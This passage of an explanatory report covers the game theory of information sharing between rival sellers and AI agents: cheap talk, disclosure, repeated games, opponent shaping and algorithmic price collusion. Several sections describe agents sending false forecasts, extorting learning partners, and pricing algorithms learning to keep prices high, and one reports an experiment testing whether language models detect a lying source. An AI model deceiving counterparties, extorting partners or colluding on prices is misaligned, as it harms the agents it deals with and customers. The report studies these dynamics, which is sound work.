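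Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (2002) credit Gal-Or with the general finding that a first mover can be worse off for having information that its follower can infer. A can't avoid this by ignoring the figure, because B knows A has it and interprets A's order accordingly.

Information can also prevent a useful trade. In 1971 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that people can insure one another against a loss only while they don't know who will suffer it. If everyone learns this in advance, no one will share the loss with the person facing it, so people who dislike risk would all have preferred not to know.

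Sharing can weaken the incentive to gather information. *Constraining Information Sharing to Improve Cooperative Information Gathering* (Rochlin and Sarne, 2014) gives the example of two travel agents looking for the cheapest way to reach a conference. They compare findings only after both have stopped searching, so sharing doesn't hurt the sender. But each searches less because they expect to benefit from the other's work. Rochlin and Sarne tried excluding agents from the exchange at random. They also tried charging agents a fee to take part and throwing the money away. In a wide range of numerical examples, both methods left every agent better off because the agents searched harder on their own.

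### Agreements between pairs

In a market with three or more agents, two can agree to share information and leave the others out. Currarini and Feri studied such agreements between firms that compete by choosing how much to produce. They call a set of agreements stable if no firm wants to end one of its agreements and no two firms both want to add one between them.

When firms' readings of demand are correlated, two firms that share their readings privately learn more about demand and can better predict what the outsiders have seen and how much they will produce, while the outsiders learn nothing. Industry-wide pooling lacks this advantage, which grows with the number of outsiders. With enough firms and enough correlation, some pair will want to exchange information even if the goods are identical, a case in which industry-wide pooling would lower every firm's profit.

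Such agreements can shut out a firm that wants to join. The survey describes four firms that sell identical goods, where three of the firms share information with one another. If the correlation between readings is above 0.71, the fourth firm would like an agreement with any of the others, but they all prefer not to have one because they can already infer most of what it knows from their own readings.

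Currarini and Feri also prove that, with at least three firms, a market in which every pair shares is always stable, but their definition of stability lets a firm end only one agreement at a time. Suppose three shops sell identical jackets, and each has a piece of news, unrelated to the others', about the demand they all face. If every pair shares, the news adds 18.75 to each shop's expected profit. That amount falls to 17.4 for a shop that drops one partner, but rises to 25 for a shop that drops both. Currarini and Feri acknowledge that full sharing can break down in some markets if firms are free to end all their agreements at once.

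### Rivals that pool training data

Competing firms may also consider pooling the data they use to train machine-learning models. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023) note in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors* that these firms share data to lower their costs or improve their products, whereas firms in older models share information to reduce their uncertainty about the market.

The paper's main example has the same structure as the jacket market, except that more data lowers a firm's costs. When two firms choose quantities, the paper's formula implies that a firm gains from complete pooling if twice its own saving per unit is more than g times its rival's. Firms with equally large data sets therefore always gain.

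Suppose A has twice as much data as B, and the avoidable part of each firm's costs is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data it has. Pooling then saves B 3.3 times as much per jacket as it saves A. At g = 0.5, A accepts because it can tolerate B saving up to 4 times as much as it does. At g = 1, the limit is 2, so A refuses.

Pooling data is more attractive when the learning task is hard, because both firms still benefit from more examples. On an easy task, the firm with more data has already learned most of what it can, so pooling mainly helps its rival catch up.

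*Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau, 2026) studies firms that compete directly on the quality of their models, as search engines do. A firm's profit is its market share multiplied by its precision, the probability that a customer who visits will accept its offer. More precise firms attract more customers, so a firm that gives data to a rival and gets none back always lowers its own profit.

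Suppose the larger of two firms has a precision of 0.8 and the smaller has 0.6, and that customers divide in proportion to precision. The larger firm has 57% of the market and a profit of 0.457. If both firms received all the data and reached a precision of 0.9, they would split the market evenly and the larger firm's profit would fall to 0.45. The larger firm would therefore refuse to share, even though sharing would raise the two firms' combined profit.

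Colin-Mourre and colleagues propose a contract that multiplies every firm's precision by the same factor. The larger firm gets all the data and reaches a precision of 0.9, while the smaller gets just enough to reach 0.675. Market shares stay the same, and both firms' profits rise by 12.5%. No firm gains by pretending to have less data than it does. In tests on data from a hotel recommendation system, the gains were larger when the learning task was harder and when the firms started with similar amounts of data.

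The contract needs a trusted party to collect the data and hand out the agreed amounts. Without one, each firm would still rather receive data than give it.

AI developers that compete on the quality of their models face a similar choice. However, both papers assume all the firms' data come from the same distribution, so only the amount matters. That assumption is reasonable for bookings on rival hotel sites but less convincing for AI developers, since one company may have code or conversations unlike its rivals' data and would give up more by sharing them.

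### From firms to software agents

The mathematics applies to any agents, human or not, that maximise their own profits, understand the game and commit to sharing before they see their news. The reasoning about substitutes and complements also works outside ordinary markets. For example, if two agents choose routes for delivery vans, a road that one uses heavily becomes less attractive to the other. Telling a rival about a road that has just reopened therefore resembles sharing demand news when agents choose quantities.

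The exact thresholds apply less well to other settings. The limit of 0.83 assumes two sellers, linear demand and unrelated pieces of news. Clarke defends this kind of model as an approximation to more general ones, which is a good reason to trust the direction of an effect more than its size.

Some agents are also hard to place in a single row of the table. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises on competition policy, lists some commodity markets and electricity generation as markets where firms mainly choose quantities. An online shop chooses both its stock and its prices. Kirby cites a proof by Kreps and Scheinkman that firms which choose their capacity first and their prices second can reach the same result as if they had chosen quantities, at least when they have full information. Agents that order jackets weeks ahead may therefore have a reason to withhold their forecasts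 even if they change their prices every hour.

There is also little evidence from real firms to apply to AI agents. Currarini and Feri's survey found little empirical work on information sharing in oligopolies, mainly because the practice is often illegal and firms don't leave usable records of it. Currarini and Feri recommend laboratory experiments instead, which are much easier to run with software agents than with companies.

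## Can the agents trust what they tell each other?

The results for rival sellers assume that every message is true. If A can send B any forecast it likes, B has to consider whether A would have sent the same forecast even if it were false.

In the market where the agents choose quantities and g is 0.5, A always wants B to believe that demand is weak, because B then offers fewer jackets. If B trusts A's reports and the northern news is good, A earns 1,936 by reporting it honestly and 2,116 by reporting bad news, since B responds by cutting its average offer to 36 jackets and A offers 46. A would therefore report bad news every month, so B learns nothing from the reports and should ignore them.

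Agents that choose prices have the opposite temptation. A wants B to charge more, so it would report strong demand every month. Sharing demand news was the dominant strategy in that market, but only because the agents couldn't lie. If they can lie, neither can trust the other's reports, even though both would gain from sharing accurate ones.

### When talk is worth listening to

Game theorists call unchecked reports like these cheap talk. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out that such messages still matter if the listener acts on them, and that a speaker has no reason to mislead a listener whose mistakes would hurt the speaker too.

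In one example, a company is about to hire Sally, who knows her own ability. A demanding job suits her if her ability is high, and an easier one if it is low. Both she and the company lose from a mismatch, so she tells the truth and the company can believe her. But if the demanding job pays so well that Sally wants it either way, she will claim high ability regardless, and the company learns nothing from her claim.

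Even when Sally has no reason to lie, there is another equilibrium in which the company ignores everything she says, so she gains nothing by saying anything informative. Farrell and Rabin consider this outcome absurd for people who share a language. In their view, listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Language-model agents also share a language, so this view probably fits them better than it fits programs that have to invent a code.

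### Promises to cooperate

Agents can also talk about what they plan to do. In the original jacket market, where each agent earns 13 if both share and 10 if both withhold, A might tell B, "I will share my forecast."

Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to such a promise. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if being believed gives the speaker a reason to keep it. A's promise fails both tests. A gains 5 from B's forecast whether or not A intends to share, so A would make the promise either way. If B believed it and shared, A would earn 15 by breaking the promise and 13 by keeping it.

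A promise can be credible when the agents only need to coordinate. Suppose A and B want to use the same file format for a joint catalogue and don't care which. A has no reason to name a format it won't use, and if B believes A and chooses that format, A will want to use it too.

In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann raised a harder case, a version of the stag hunt. Two hunters each choose between hunting stag, which requires both of them, and catching rabbits alone.

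| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Hunt rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

The hunters are in a Nash equilibrium if both hunt stag or both hunt rabbits. A promise to hunt stag is self-committing, because a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag does best by joining in. But it isn't self-signalling, because a hunter who plans to catch rabbits also wants the other to hunt stag, which leaves more rabbits and raises the rabbit hunter's payoff from 7 to 8. Aumann concluded that the hunters can learn nothing from an agreement to hunt stag about what they will do. Hunting stag is also risky, since it is the better choice only if the other hunter is more than 7/8 likely to do the same.

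Farrell and Rabin took this argument seriously but suspected that talking would help anyway. Charness tested this in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000) with students in Barcelona who played for money. One member of each pair sent a written note saying what they intended to do, and then both chose. With Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten, both chose the equivalent of stag in 77 of 90 cases (86%). When nobody could send a note, this happened 17% of the time.

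The students weren't simply keeping their word. In a prisoner's dilemma with the same kind of notes, 71 of 90 senders promised to cooperate, but only about one in ten of them did.

When senders had to choose their action before writing the note, the stag hunt results were much closer to those without notes. This suggests that a software agent's message may deserve less trust if the agent chooses its action first and then writes whatever helps that action succeed.

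The jacket market would become a stag hunt if an agent that withheld information while the other shared earned 12 instead of 15, for instance because of a penalty of 3. It would then be an equilibrium for both agents to share, and a promise to share might help them reach it.

### Vague messages

When two agents' interests only partly align, a speaker may want to exaggerate slightly. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that messages can still carry information, but they have to be imprecise.

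Suppose B pays for an advertisement in the north that helps both shops. The right amount for B to spend is t, which is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. Only A knows t, and because A pays nothing, it wants B to spend $100 more than t. Each agent's loss is the square of the difference between what B spends and what that agent wants B to spend.

If B believed exact figures, A would always add $100, so B can't trust them. But B can trust A to say whether t is "low" or "high" if the dividing line is $300. B then spends $150 after "low" and $650 after "high", the midpoints of the two ranges. When t is exactly $300, A wants B to spend $400, which is equally far from both amounts. A therefore prefers $150 when t is below $300 and $650 when it is above, so A has no reason to lie.

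This works because A can't exaggerate by a small amount. Its only possible lie moves B's spending by $500, which is more than A wants when t is low. The "high" range is wider than the "low" range to offset A's preference for more spending.

A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare shows that, in general for this kind of problem, each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, the amount by which the speaker's ideal exceeds the listener's. If the bias is a fraction β of the whole scale, k different messages are possible only when β is below 1/(2k(k − 1)). The table applies these results to the advertisement. B's typical error is the square root of its average loss.

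| A's bias | Most messages possible | Dividing lines | B's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 or more | 1 (no information) | none | $289 |
| $100 | 2 | $300 | $176 |
| $50 | 3 | $133, $467 | $126 |
| $10 | 7 | six, from $23 to $737 | $57 |

Both agents do best with the largest possible number of messages, so A's temptation to exaggerate hurts A too. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected some mistakes in Crawford and Sobel's original proof and confirmed that such equilibria exist.

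Making the jacket sellers' demand reports vaguer wouldn't make them trustworthy. A wants B to expect the weakest possible demand whatever the true figure is, so even if A could say only "low" or "high", it would always say "low".

### Why silence can reveal everything

The alternative to cheap talk is verifiable disclosure, in which an agent can show evidence, such as a signed sales record or a laboratory certificate, or stay silent, but cannot lie. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that this can lead agents to disclose everything, even though they don't have to. In *Good news and bad news*, Milgrom found that buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be bad for his product.

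Suppose A wants to sell B some surplus jackets. A has a laboratory certificate that grades them from one to five stars, with each grade equally likely. B will pay $10 per star it expects. B knows that A has the certificate, and A can show it for free.

1. If A never showed its certificate, B would expect three stars on average and pay $30. With four or five stars, A could get $40 or $50 by showing the certificate, so it would do so.
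2. Silence now means one, two or three stars. B expects two and pays $20, so A would also show a three-star certificate.
3. Silence then means one or two stars, and B pays $15. A would show a two-star certificate to get $20.
4. Only one-star jackets remain, so B pays $10 for jackets without a certificate, and A can't gain by hiding the grade.

Economists call this process unravelling. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) gives the same argument for companies deciding what to tell investors.

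Unravelling could even get the jacket sellers out of their dilemma. If they decided whether to show their sales records only after seeing their news, each would take the other's silence to mean good news. All the news would then come out, and with g = 0.5 each agent would earn the 1,632 of mutual sharing instead of 1,625. (Sellers of identical jackets would do better to commit to silence in advance, since sharing lowers both their profits.)

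### When silence is safe

In practice, unravelling often fails, according to *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of research on disclosure, mainly in health care, education and finance.

One reason is that proof costs money, since sellers often have to pay a certifier. Suppose a certificate costs A $12. It is worth buying for jackets with four or five stars, but A would keep only $18 from a certified three-star jacket. B pays $20 when A stays silent about jackets with one, two or three stars, so A doesn't certify the three-star ones. The process stops there, and B can't tell decent jackets from poor ones.

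Unravelling can also stop because B doesn't know whether A has the information. Suppose certificates are free again, but there is a 50% chance that the laboratory never tested the jackets. If A hides only one-star and two-star results, B expects about 2.6 stars and pays about $26 when A shows nothing. That is more than A could get by showing either result, so A hides both, and B can't tell those jackets from untested ones. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes the same behaviour in a seller whose tests sometimes give no clear result, and says that such a seller always withholds some information.

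This exception matters for software agents, because an outsider rarely knows what data an agent has seen. An agent can prove it has a record by showing it, but it has almost no way to prove it has none. An honest "I have no data" therefore looks the same as a refusal to answer.

Proving a claim can also reveal information that a rival can use. If A's only evidence of weak northern demand is its order book, showing the book would tell B who A's customers are. In the jacket market with g = 0.5, A earns 1,296 if it shows bad news and 1,156 if it stays silent and B takes silence to mean good news. Showing the book therefore gains A 140, so A would keep it private if B could use it to take business worth more than that. A proof that confirms the demand figure without naming customers would avoid this problem.

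Quality certificates can have a similar effect when both sides sell to the public. Hotz and Xiao (2006) found that firms may hide the quality of their products, whether good or bad, even when disclosure is free. Better-informed customers may respond more strongly to price differences, which forces competing firms to lower their prices.

The sender also has to know which reaction it wants. A would show bad news to a competitor so that the competitor cuts its stock, but good news to a seller of rain trousers, whose extra stock would help A sell jackets. If A isn't sure which kind of shop B is, it may not want to show anything, and B can't tell what the silence means. *Silence is Safest* is about this kind of uncertainty over the audience's preferences.

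Each of these exceptions depends on facts about the market that an agent would have to estimate. The argument also holds only if B notices that something is missing and asks why.

### Agents that calculate what to say

A software agent can treat sending a message like any other action. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee (2001), in *Rational Communication in Multi-Agent Environments*, built agents that predict how each possible message would change what the others do. The value of a message is the agent's expected payoff if it sends the message minus its expected payoff if it doesn't. The agent sends the message with the highest value, or stays silent if none has a positive value.

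In the main example, two robots gather information from two observation points, one worth 2 and the other worth 4. Each robot's travel cost is 1 to the point nearer to it and 2 to the other. The first robot's payoff is the value of everything the two robots observe minus its own travel cost, so the robots' interests overlap much more than the jacket sellers' do.

The better point is close to the second robot, but the first robot estimates only a 10% chance that the second can see it through the trees. Without a message, the first robot's best plan is to go there itself, for a payoff of 4 − 2 = 2. If it tells the second robot about the point, the second goes there and the first takes the point closer to itself, for a payoff of 2 + 4 − 1 = 5. The message is worth the difference, 3. Announcing "I will observe from the better point" would be worth only 1.

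A message's value also depends on how likely it is to arrive. If that chance is below 1/6, telling the second robot about the point is worthless, because the first robot would still go there itself. In another case, sending a truthful acknowledgement over an unreliable channel lowers the speaker's expected payoff.

Selfish agents have no reason to answer a question just because another agent asks it. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee suggest treating questions as admissions of ignorance. Suppose only one tree stands in the way and the first robot is 99% sure that the second can see through it. Telling the second robot about the better point would then be worth 0.04 to the first, less than the 0.1 that sending the message subtracts from its payoff. But if the second robot says, "I cannot see through the tree," the information becomes worth 3, and the first robot sends it for its own benefit.

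Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee also asked 32 graduate students to choose messages in simulated air defence, where two batteries had to avoid shooting at the same missile. In three scenarios, 69% to 84% of the students picked the message that the program ranked first.

The method works out what a speaker should say, but not whether the listener should believe it. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee assume that announcements of intentions are truthful, and their agents consider only the immediate effect of each message. In the jacket market with g = 0.5, such an agent, if it were able to lie, would value a false report of bad news at 91 if B believed it. It would start lying at once, without considering that B would eventually stop listening.

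### A listener with one lying source

An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) tested whether language models notice when another agent is lying to them. In each episode, a model made ten to fifteen decisions about a situation it couldn't see, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on reports from four scripted scouts, each describing part of the situation, such as the speed of one route.

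One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. Nobody told the listener that any of its sources might be unreliable.

Anthropic compared the models with two simple policies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports and ignores contradictions. "Learn who lies" drops a scout's reports once contradictions with two other scouts have exposed it as a liar. The gap between the two policies' results shows how much a listener could gain by working out whom to believe.

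The models chose routes less accurately as the bad scout lied more often. Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85%, while the accuracy of Anthropic's smaller Sonnet models fell to 62%. Guessing between two routes would give 50%. Newer models closed more of the gap between the two policies, and Anthropic found the same ranking in four scenarios.

A real competitor would be harder to catch than this scout, because it could tell the truth for months to gain B's trust and then lie when B faces an important decision. The listener in the experiment could also compare the dishonest source with three honest ones. In the jacket market, only A can see northern demand, so B can't check A's report until the month's sales come in.

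### Too trusting or too suspicious

A listener could protect itself by rejecting any report that contradicts the majority. It would quickly learn to ignore the lying scout, but it would also ignore an honest agent that alone knew something important. Groups of Anthropic's models also often missed the right answer when the decisive facts were spread among individual members. Anthropic warns that making agents generally more sceptical or more trusting would reduce one kind of mistake and increase the other.

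How much evidence B needs also depends on what it stands to gain or lose. Suppose A warns B that a supplier's zips break. Dropping the supplier saves B 5 if the warning is true and loses B 2 if it is false, so B should drop the supplier if the chance that the warning is true is above 2/7, or about 29%. If the saving were only 2 and the loss were 5, that chance would have to be above 5/7, or about 71%. If A's warnings are right half the time, B should therefore act on this one in the first case but not in the second.

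People rely on institutions and reputation, as well as good judgement, to deal with this problem. Courts give less weight to a witness who has something to gain, but they also protect a lone witness. Sellers caught lying lose their reputation. Anthropic notes that AI agents don't yet have equivalent arrangements. They enter a market with no reputation to lose, and the agents they deal with may not remember them.

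## Do repeated dealings and learning lead to cooperation?

So far the jacket sellers have decided only once whether to share. If they decide again each month, before seeing that month's news, each can base its decision on what the other did earlier. A seller that withholds its forecast one month may then lose access to its rival's forecasts in later months.

### When the threat of ending cooperation works

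In the market where the agents choose quantities and g is 0.5, sharing costs the sender c = 9 and brings the receiver b = 16. Each agent earns 7 more a month if both share than if both withhold. If only one shares, the other earns 16 more than if both withhold.

Suppose both agents use a strategy called grim trigger: share until someone withholds, then withhold for ever. Let δ be the weight an agent places on next month's profit relative to this month's. It reflects both impatience and the chance that the dealings will end. If A always shares, its gains are worth

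7 + 7δ + 7δ² + … = 7/(1 − δ).

If A withholds this month, it gains 16 now and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good when 7/(1 − δ) ≥ 16, so δ must be at least 9/16, or about 0.56. For any b and c, the same steps give

δ ≥ c/b.

The threat is credible because, once sharing has ended, withholding is each agent's best reply to the other.

A weight of 0.56 on future profit is easy to reach. Agents that care about future profit as much as present profit reach it if each month has a 56% chance of being followed by another. With that chance, their dealings last 2.3 months on average.

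In the jacket market, the formulas for b and c give c/b = g + g²/4. The size of the swings in demand cancels out, so the ratio depends only on how close the competition is. At g = 0.2 the threshold is 0.21. Above g = 0.83 it exceeds 1, so mutual sharing would lower both profits and no threat could sustain it.

### What breaks the threat

If two agents know that their dealings end in December, neither can lose future cooperation by withholding information that month, so both withhold it. Sharing in November then can't secure cooperation in December, so both withhold in November too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. The agents can avoid this if the end date is uncertain.

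Suppose B notices only half the time that A has withheld information. A still saves 9 by withholding, but its expected loss halves, so the threshold rises to 0.72. If B notices one time in ten, the threshold is 0.93. Forecasts are especially hard to police because A can send an outdated figure and blame its data.

Under grim trigger, one failed transmission ends sharing for good. Agents could instead withhold information for a fixed time and then resume sharing. Two months of punishment reduce the offender's payoff by 7δ + 7δ², which outweighs the 9 it saved by defecting if δ is at least 0.74. One month is never enough, because it reduces the payoff by at most 7.

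A threat to stop sharing has little effect on an agent that is about to change partners. If a pair stays together each month with probability m, and new partners know nothing of the past, the threat can sustain sharing only if δ × m is at least 9/16. With δ = 0.9, the pair must have at least a 62.5% chance of staying together each month.

Reputation can help agents cooperate because it lets a new partner punish an agent for what it did to someone else. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) trained ten agents that judged one another from their own dealings and from gossip. Cooperation declined when the experimenters removed either source.

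### The folk theorem

Mutual sharing is only one of many possible equilibria. The folk theorem states that if agents are patient enough, a Nash equilibrium can yield almost any average payoffs that are possible in the game, as long as each agent gets more than it could guarantee itself. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) notes that the theorem doesn't predict which equilibrium the agents will reach.

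Some of these equilibria are lopsided. Suppose B shares every month and A shares in only 60% of months. A gains 16 − 0.6 × 9 = 10.6 a month, and B gains 0.6 × 16 − 9 = 0.6. If A threatens to stop sharing altogether unless B accepts this arrangement, B does better to accept as long as its δ is at least 0.94. Mutual withholding is also an equilibrium no matter how patient the agents are.

Other equilibria are bad for customers. Ignoring the news, if each shop cuts its stock from 40 jackets to about 33, each earns 1,667 instead of 1,600. Grim trigger sustains these cuts whenever δ is at least 0.51, a lower threshold than sharing requires. So agents patient enough to keep sharing forecasts are also patient enough to collude on quantities.

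### Punishment when the value of information changes

The value of a forecast is constant in the jacket market, but Ntemos and colleagues let it vary. Two agents track a hidden state that changes at random, with odds that depend only on its current value. At every step, each agent gets a noisy reading of the state, but it must decide whether to send the reading to the other agent before seeing it.

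Sending a reading reduces the sender's payoff by a fixed amount. The benefit of receiving one is the expected fall in the receiver's uncertainty about the state, measured by entropy. Each agent sends either its exact reading or nothing, and can see whether the other sent a reading.

These agents never share when the last round is fixed, so Ntemos and colleagues propose a constrained grim trigger strategy for games with no fixed last round. An agent shares as long as both agents have always shared and its belief about the state lies in a chosen cooperation region. Outside that region, the expected future benefit of sharing may not outweigh the payoff lost by sending. Once the belief leaves the region, the agents stop sharing and never resume.

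Ntemos and colleagues prove several results about this strategy:

- An agent whose partner uses a constrained grim trigger can do no better than to use one itself.
- In equilibrium, both agents must have the same cooperation region, because sending a reading is a waste when the other agent is about to stop.
- There is a single largest equilibrium region, and it gives both agents at least as much as any other.
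- If beliefs can never leave a region, and a reading there is always worth at least r, the agents can keep sharing whenever δ is at least c/r.

The last condition is the c/b threshold with b at its lowest value. An empty region is also always an equilibrium, so the agents may never start sharing.

To approximate the largest region of beliefs in which the agents share information, the paper's algorithm starts with every possible belief and repeatedly removes those at which an agent would rather withhold its readings. In simulations, the region shrank when one agent's sensor improved from 60% to 65% accuracy, because that agent then had less to gain from its partner's readings.

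Ntemos and colleagues acknowledge that their strategies are sensitive to errors and that their agents cannot lie. In the jacket market, however, A could send a false forecast every month and appear to be cooperating.

### How independent learners drift to defection

These results show that a punishment strategy can be stable, but not how an agent would come to use one. Many AI agents use reinforcement learning, trying actions and repeating those that bring higher payoffs. An independent learner treats the other agents as part of its environment.

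Suppose A keeps one estimate of what it earns by sharing and another of what it earns by withholding. After each month, it updates the estimate for the action it took:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (payoff − old estimate).

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. With α = 0.1, a payoff of 7 raises an estimate of −1 to −0.2. A one-shot dilemma has no later state to consider, so this is the whole rule. Learning proceeds as follows, with payoffs again measured relative to mutual withholding.

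1. At first, both agents share about half the time. A's estimate for sharing settles near 0.5 × 16 − 9 = −1, and its estimate for withholding settles near 8.
2. A therefore withholds most of the time and tries sharing only occasionally. B has learned the same thing and does likewise.
3. Once B shares only 5% of the time, A's estimates fall to −8.2 for sharing and 0.8 for withholding. A is earning less than at the start, but withholding still looks better by 9.

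A's estimates don't register that B is learning too. As far as A can tell, the market has simply got worse.

If the agents meet repeatedly and remember the last round, B can respond to what A does. Wolfe and Plotkin measure this response by B's reciprocity, r, which is how much more likely B is to cooperate after A cooperates than after A defects. If A cooperates slightly more, it loses c and gains b × r for each extra unit of cooperation. A learner that adjusts its behavior in whichever direction raises its payoff therefore cooperates more only if r is above c/b, which is again 9/16 in the jacket market. In a one-shot game r is zero, so cooperation always declines.

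Even in a repeated game, agents may lose their reciprocity before it leads to cooperation. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 learners with c/b = 0.5. When all had the same learning rate, they ended up always defecting. When learning rates varied, they moved to generous tit-for-tat, a strategy that returns cooperation and forgives some defections. In both populations, the agents first stopped forgiving defections. In the population with varied rates, slow learners stayed highly reciprocal through this phase, which gave the others a reason to cooperate. In the jacket market, generous tit-for-tat would forgive about 7/16 of withholdings, which puts reciprocity at the threshold of 9/16.

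How much independent learners cooperate can depend heavily on their environment. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, studied such learners in games where cooperating takes a series of actions. In one game, two agents gathered apples and could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other from the game. Firing earned no reward in itself. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often when apples were scarce and when a hit removed the rival for longer. In a hunting game, agents worked together more when a joint capture earned a larger reward.

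### Learning that takes the partner's learning into account

An agent that knows its partner is learning can try to influence what the partner learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced it with a method called LOLA.

Let θA and θB be the numbers that define A's and B's strategies, and let VA be A's expected payoff. A naive learner changes θA to raise VA(θA, θB), as if θB were fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise

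VA(θA, θB + ΔθB),

where ΔθB is the step B is about to take in its own learning. Since that step depends on how A behaves, A can choose a strategy that makes cooperation the more rewarding direction for B to move in.

Foerster and colleagues tested this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where each agent received −1 a round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 a round, and pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. The LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the partner's last move. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54.

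The basic version of LOLA needs access to the partner's strategy, which a rival shop would be unlikely to reveal. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that estimates the strategy from the partner's moves, using a coin-collecting game in which an agent loses 2 points when the other agent takes a coin of its colour. Agents with access to the partner's strategy chose their own colour about 80% of the time, and agents that had to estimate it did so about 60% of the time.

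LOLA also assumes that the partner is a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) points out that this assumption is false when both agents use LOLA, because each then accounts for its influence on the other's learning but not for the other's influence on its own.

### From extortion to cooperation

Shaping a naive learner can be a form of extortion. Suppose A shares 60% of the time after B has shared and never after B has withheld. A's reciprocity is 0.6, just above 9/16, so B learns to share every month. B then gains 0.6 a month and A gains 10.6, as in the lopsided equilibrium above. With this strategy, A's average gain is almost 18 times B's, whatever B does. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that a fixed strategy of this kind can steer any opponent that adapts to maximise its own return.

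However, two extortioners can end up cooperating. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents that use the history of play to adapt to a partner during a game. The agents played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs equivalent to b = 2 and c = 1. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against fixed strategies chosen at random, without being told which kind of partner it had.

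Under these conditions the agents learned to cooperate with each other. They ended up defecting if Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies or told them whom they were facing. To find out why, the researchers trained agents in stages:

1. Agents that met many fixed strategies learned to work out what a partner was doing and adapt to it within a game.
2. Weis and colleagues froze one of these agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one by exploiting its readiness to adapt.
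3. They then paired two extortioners. Each pushed the other towards cooperation during play, and further training reinforced the change.

An agent that already knows its partner's identity doesn't need to learn from the partner's moves, which makes it harder to extort and removes the pressure to cooperate. Cooperation was also less stable with the standard one of the study's two training methods. Pairs of extortioners trained this way at first moved towards cooperation but sometimes fell back into defection. Weis and colleagues suggest that large language models could learn to cooperate through extortion because they also adapt to what they have just read, but the experiments used small networks and a single game.

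In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to act as the learning rule. After each match of 20 rounds, the network changes the agent's strategy using only the agent's own payoffs and the moves the agent has seen. Unlike LOLA, it doesn't need access to the partner's strategy.

Over 50 matches of a prisoner's dilemma against this agent, a naive learner went from cooperating in about half the rounds to cooperating in 92.9% of them. The agent itself ended up cooperating in only 16.4%. When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with the agent using its final strategy from the start, the naive learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds. The cooperation therefore came from how the agent's behaviour changed over time, not from its final strategy alone. Two copies of the agent cooperated in 93.4% of rounds overall and 99.8%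 at the end. Agents from separate training runs learned to cooperate in much the same way.

The agent had the highest average score in a tournament of nine entrants, although it lost to six of its eight opponents. It gained more from cooperating than it gave up by letting some opponents finish ahead. An operator who judged agents by how often they beat their rivals would have rejected it.

Opponent shaping doesn't yet work reliably across methods and games. In the coin game, Lee and colleagues' rule behaved like an ordinary learner, with no shaping. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) reports that its method and another shaping method cooperated, with average rewards of 0.850 and 0.853. But Lee and colleagues' reconstruction of the 2024 paper's method came last in their prisoner's dilemma tournament.

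Another method, Advantage Alignment, can handle more than two agents. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes an agent using this method as giving weight to how its actions affect each of the others. The weight is positive if the agent has recently done better than expected and negative if it has done worse, which creates a kind of reciprocity. Lee and colleagues left the method out of their tournament because they couldn't reproduce its published results.

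### Pricing algorithms that learn high prices

Independent learners sometimes avoid the outcome that is worst for them. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning algorithms in a simulated market could reach high prices without communicating. When the researchers forced one seller to undercut the other for one period, the rival cut its price too, and then both prices recovered. They concluded that the algorithms had learned to punish undercutting.

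Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) re-examined that conclusion in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of sellers, each choosing among 15 prices and remembering only the last pair of prices. The sellers tried random prices less and less often as training went on. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the price a monopolist would charge, the pairs averaged 0.67.

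The researchers then switched off learning and tested the sellers' strategies. Forced undercutting produced the same price war and recovery as before, but in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, so did a forced price increase. When the sellers faced an opponent that actually used grim trigger, 77% of them undercut it within four periods, permanently losing its cooperation.

Undercutting once and then returning to the old strategy was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But the best possible plan against the same partner would have raised a seller's profit by 17.5% on average. In five pairs trained until their strategies stabilised, as in Calvano's study, the average gain was 10.4%. The sellers kept prices high because they stopped experimenting before they found a better plan.

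The sellers had also each adapted to one partner. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired sellers from different training runs, the average fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Calvano and colleagues had tried a similar swap but let learning continue. Profit gains dropped from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods.

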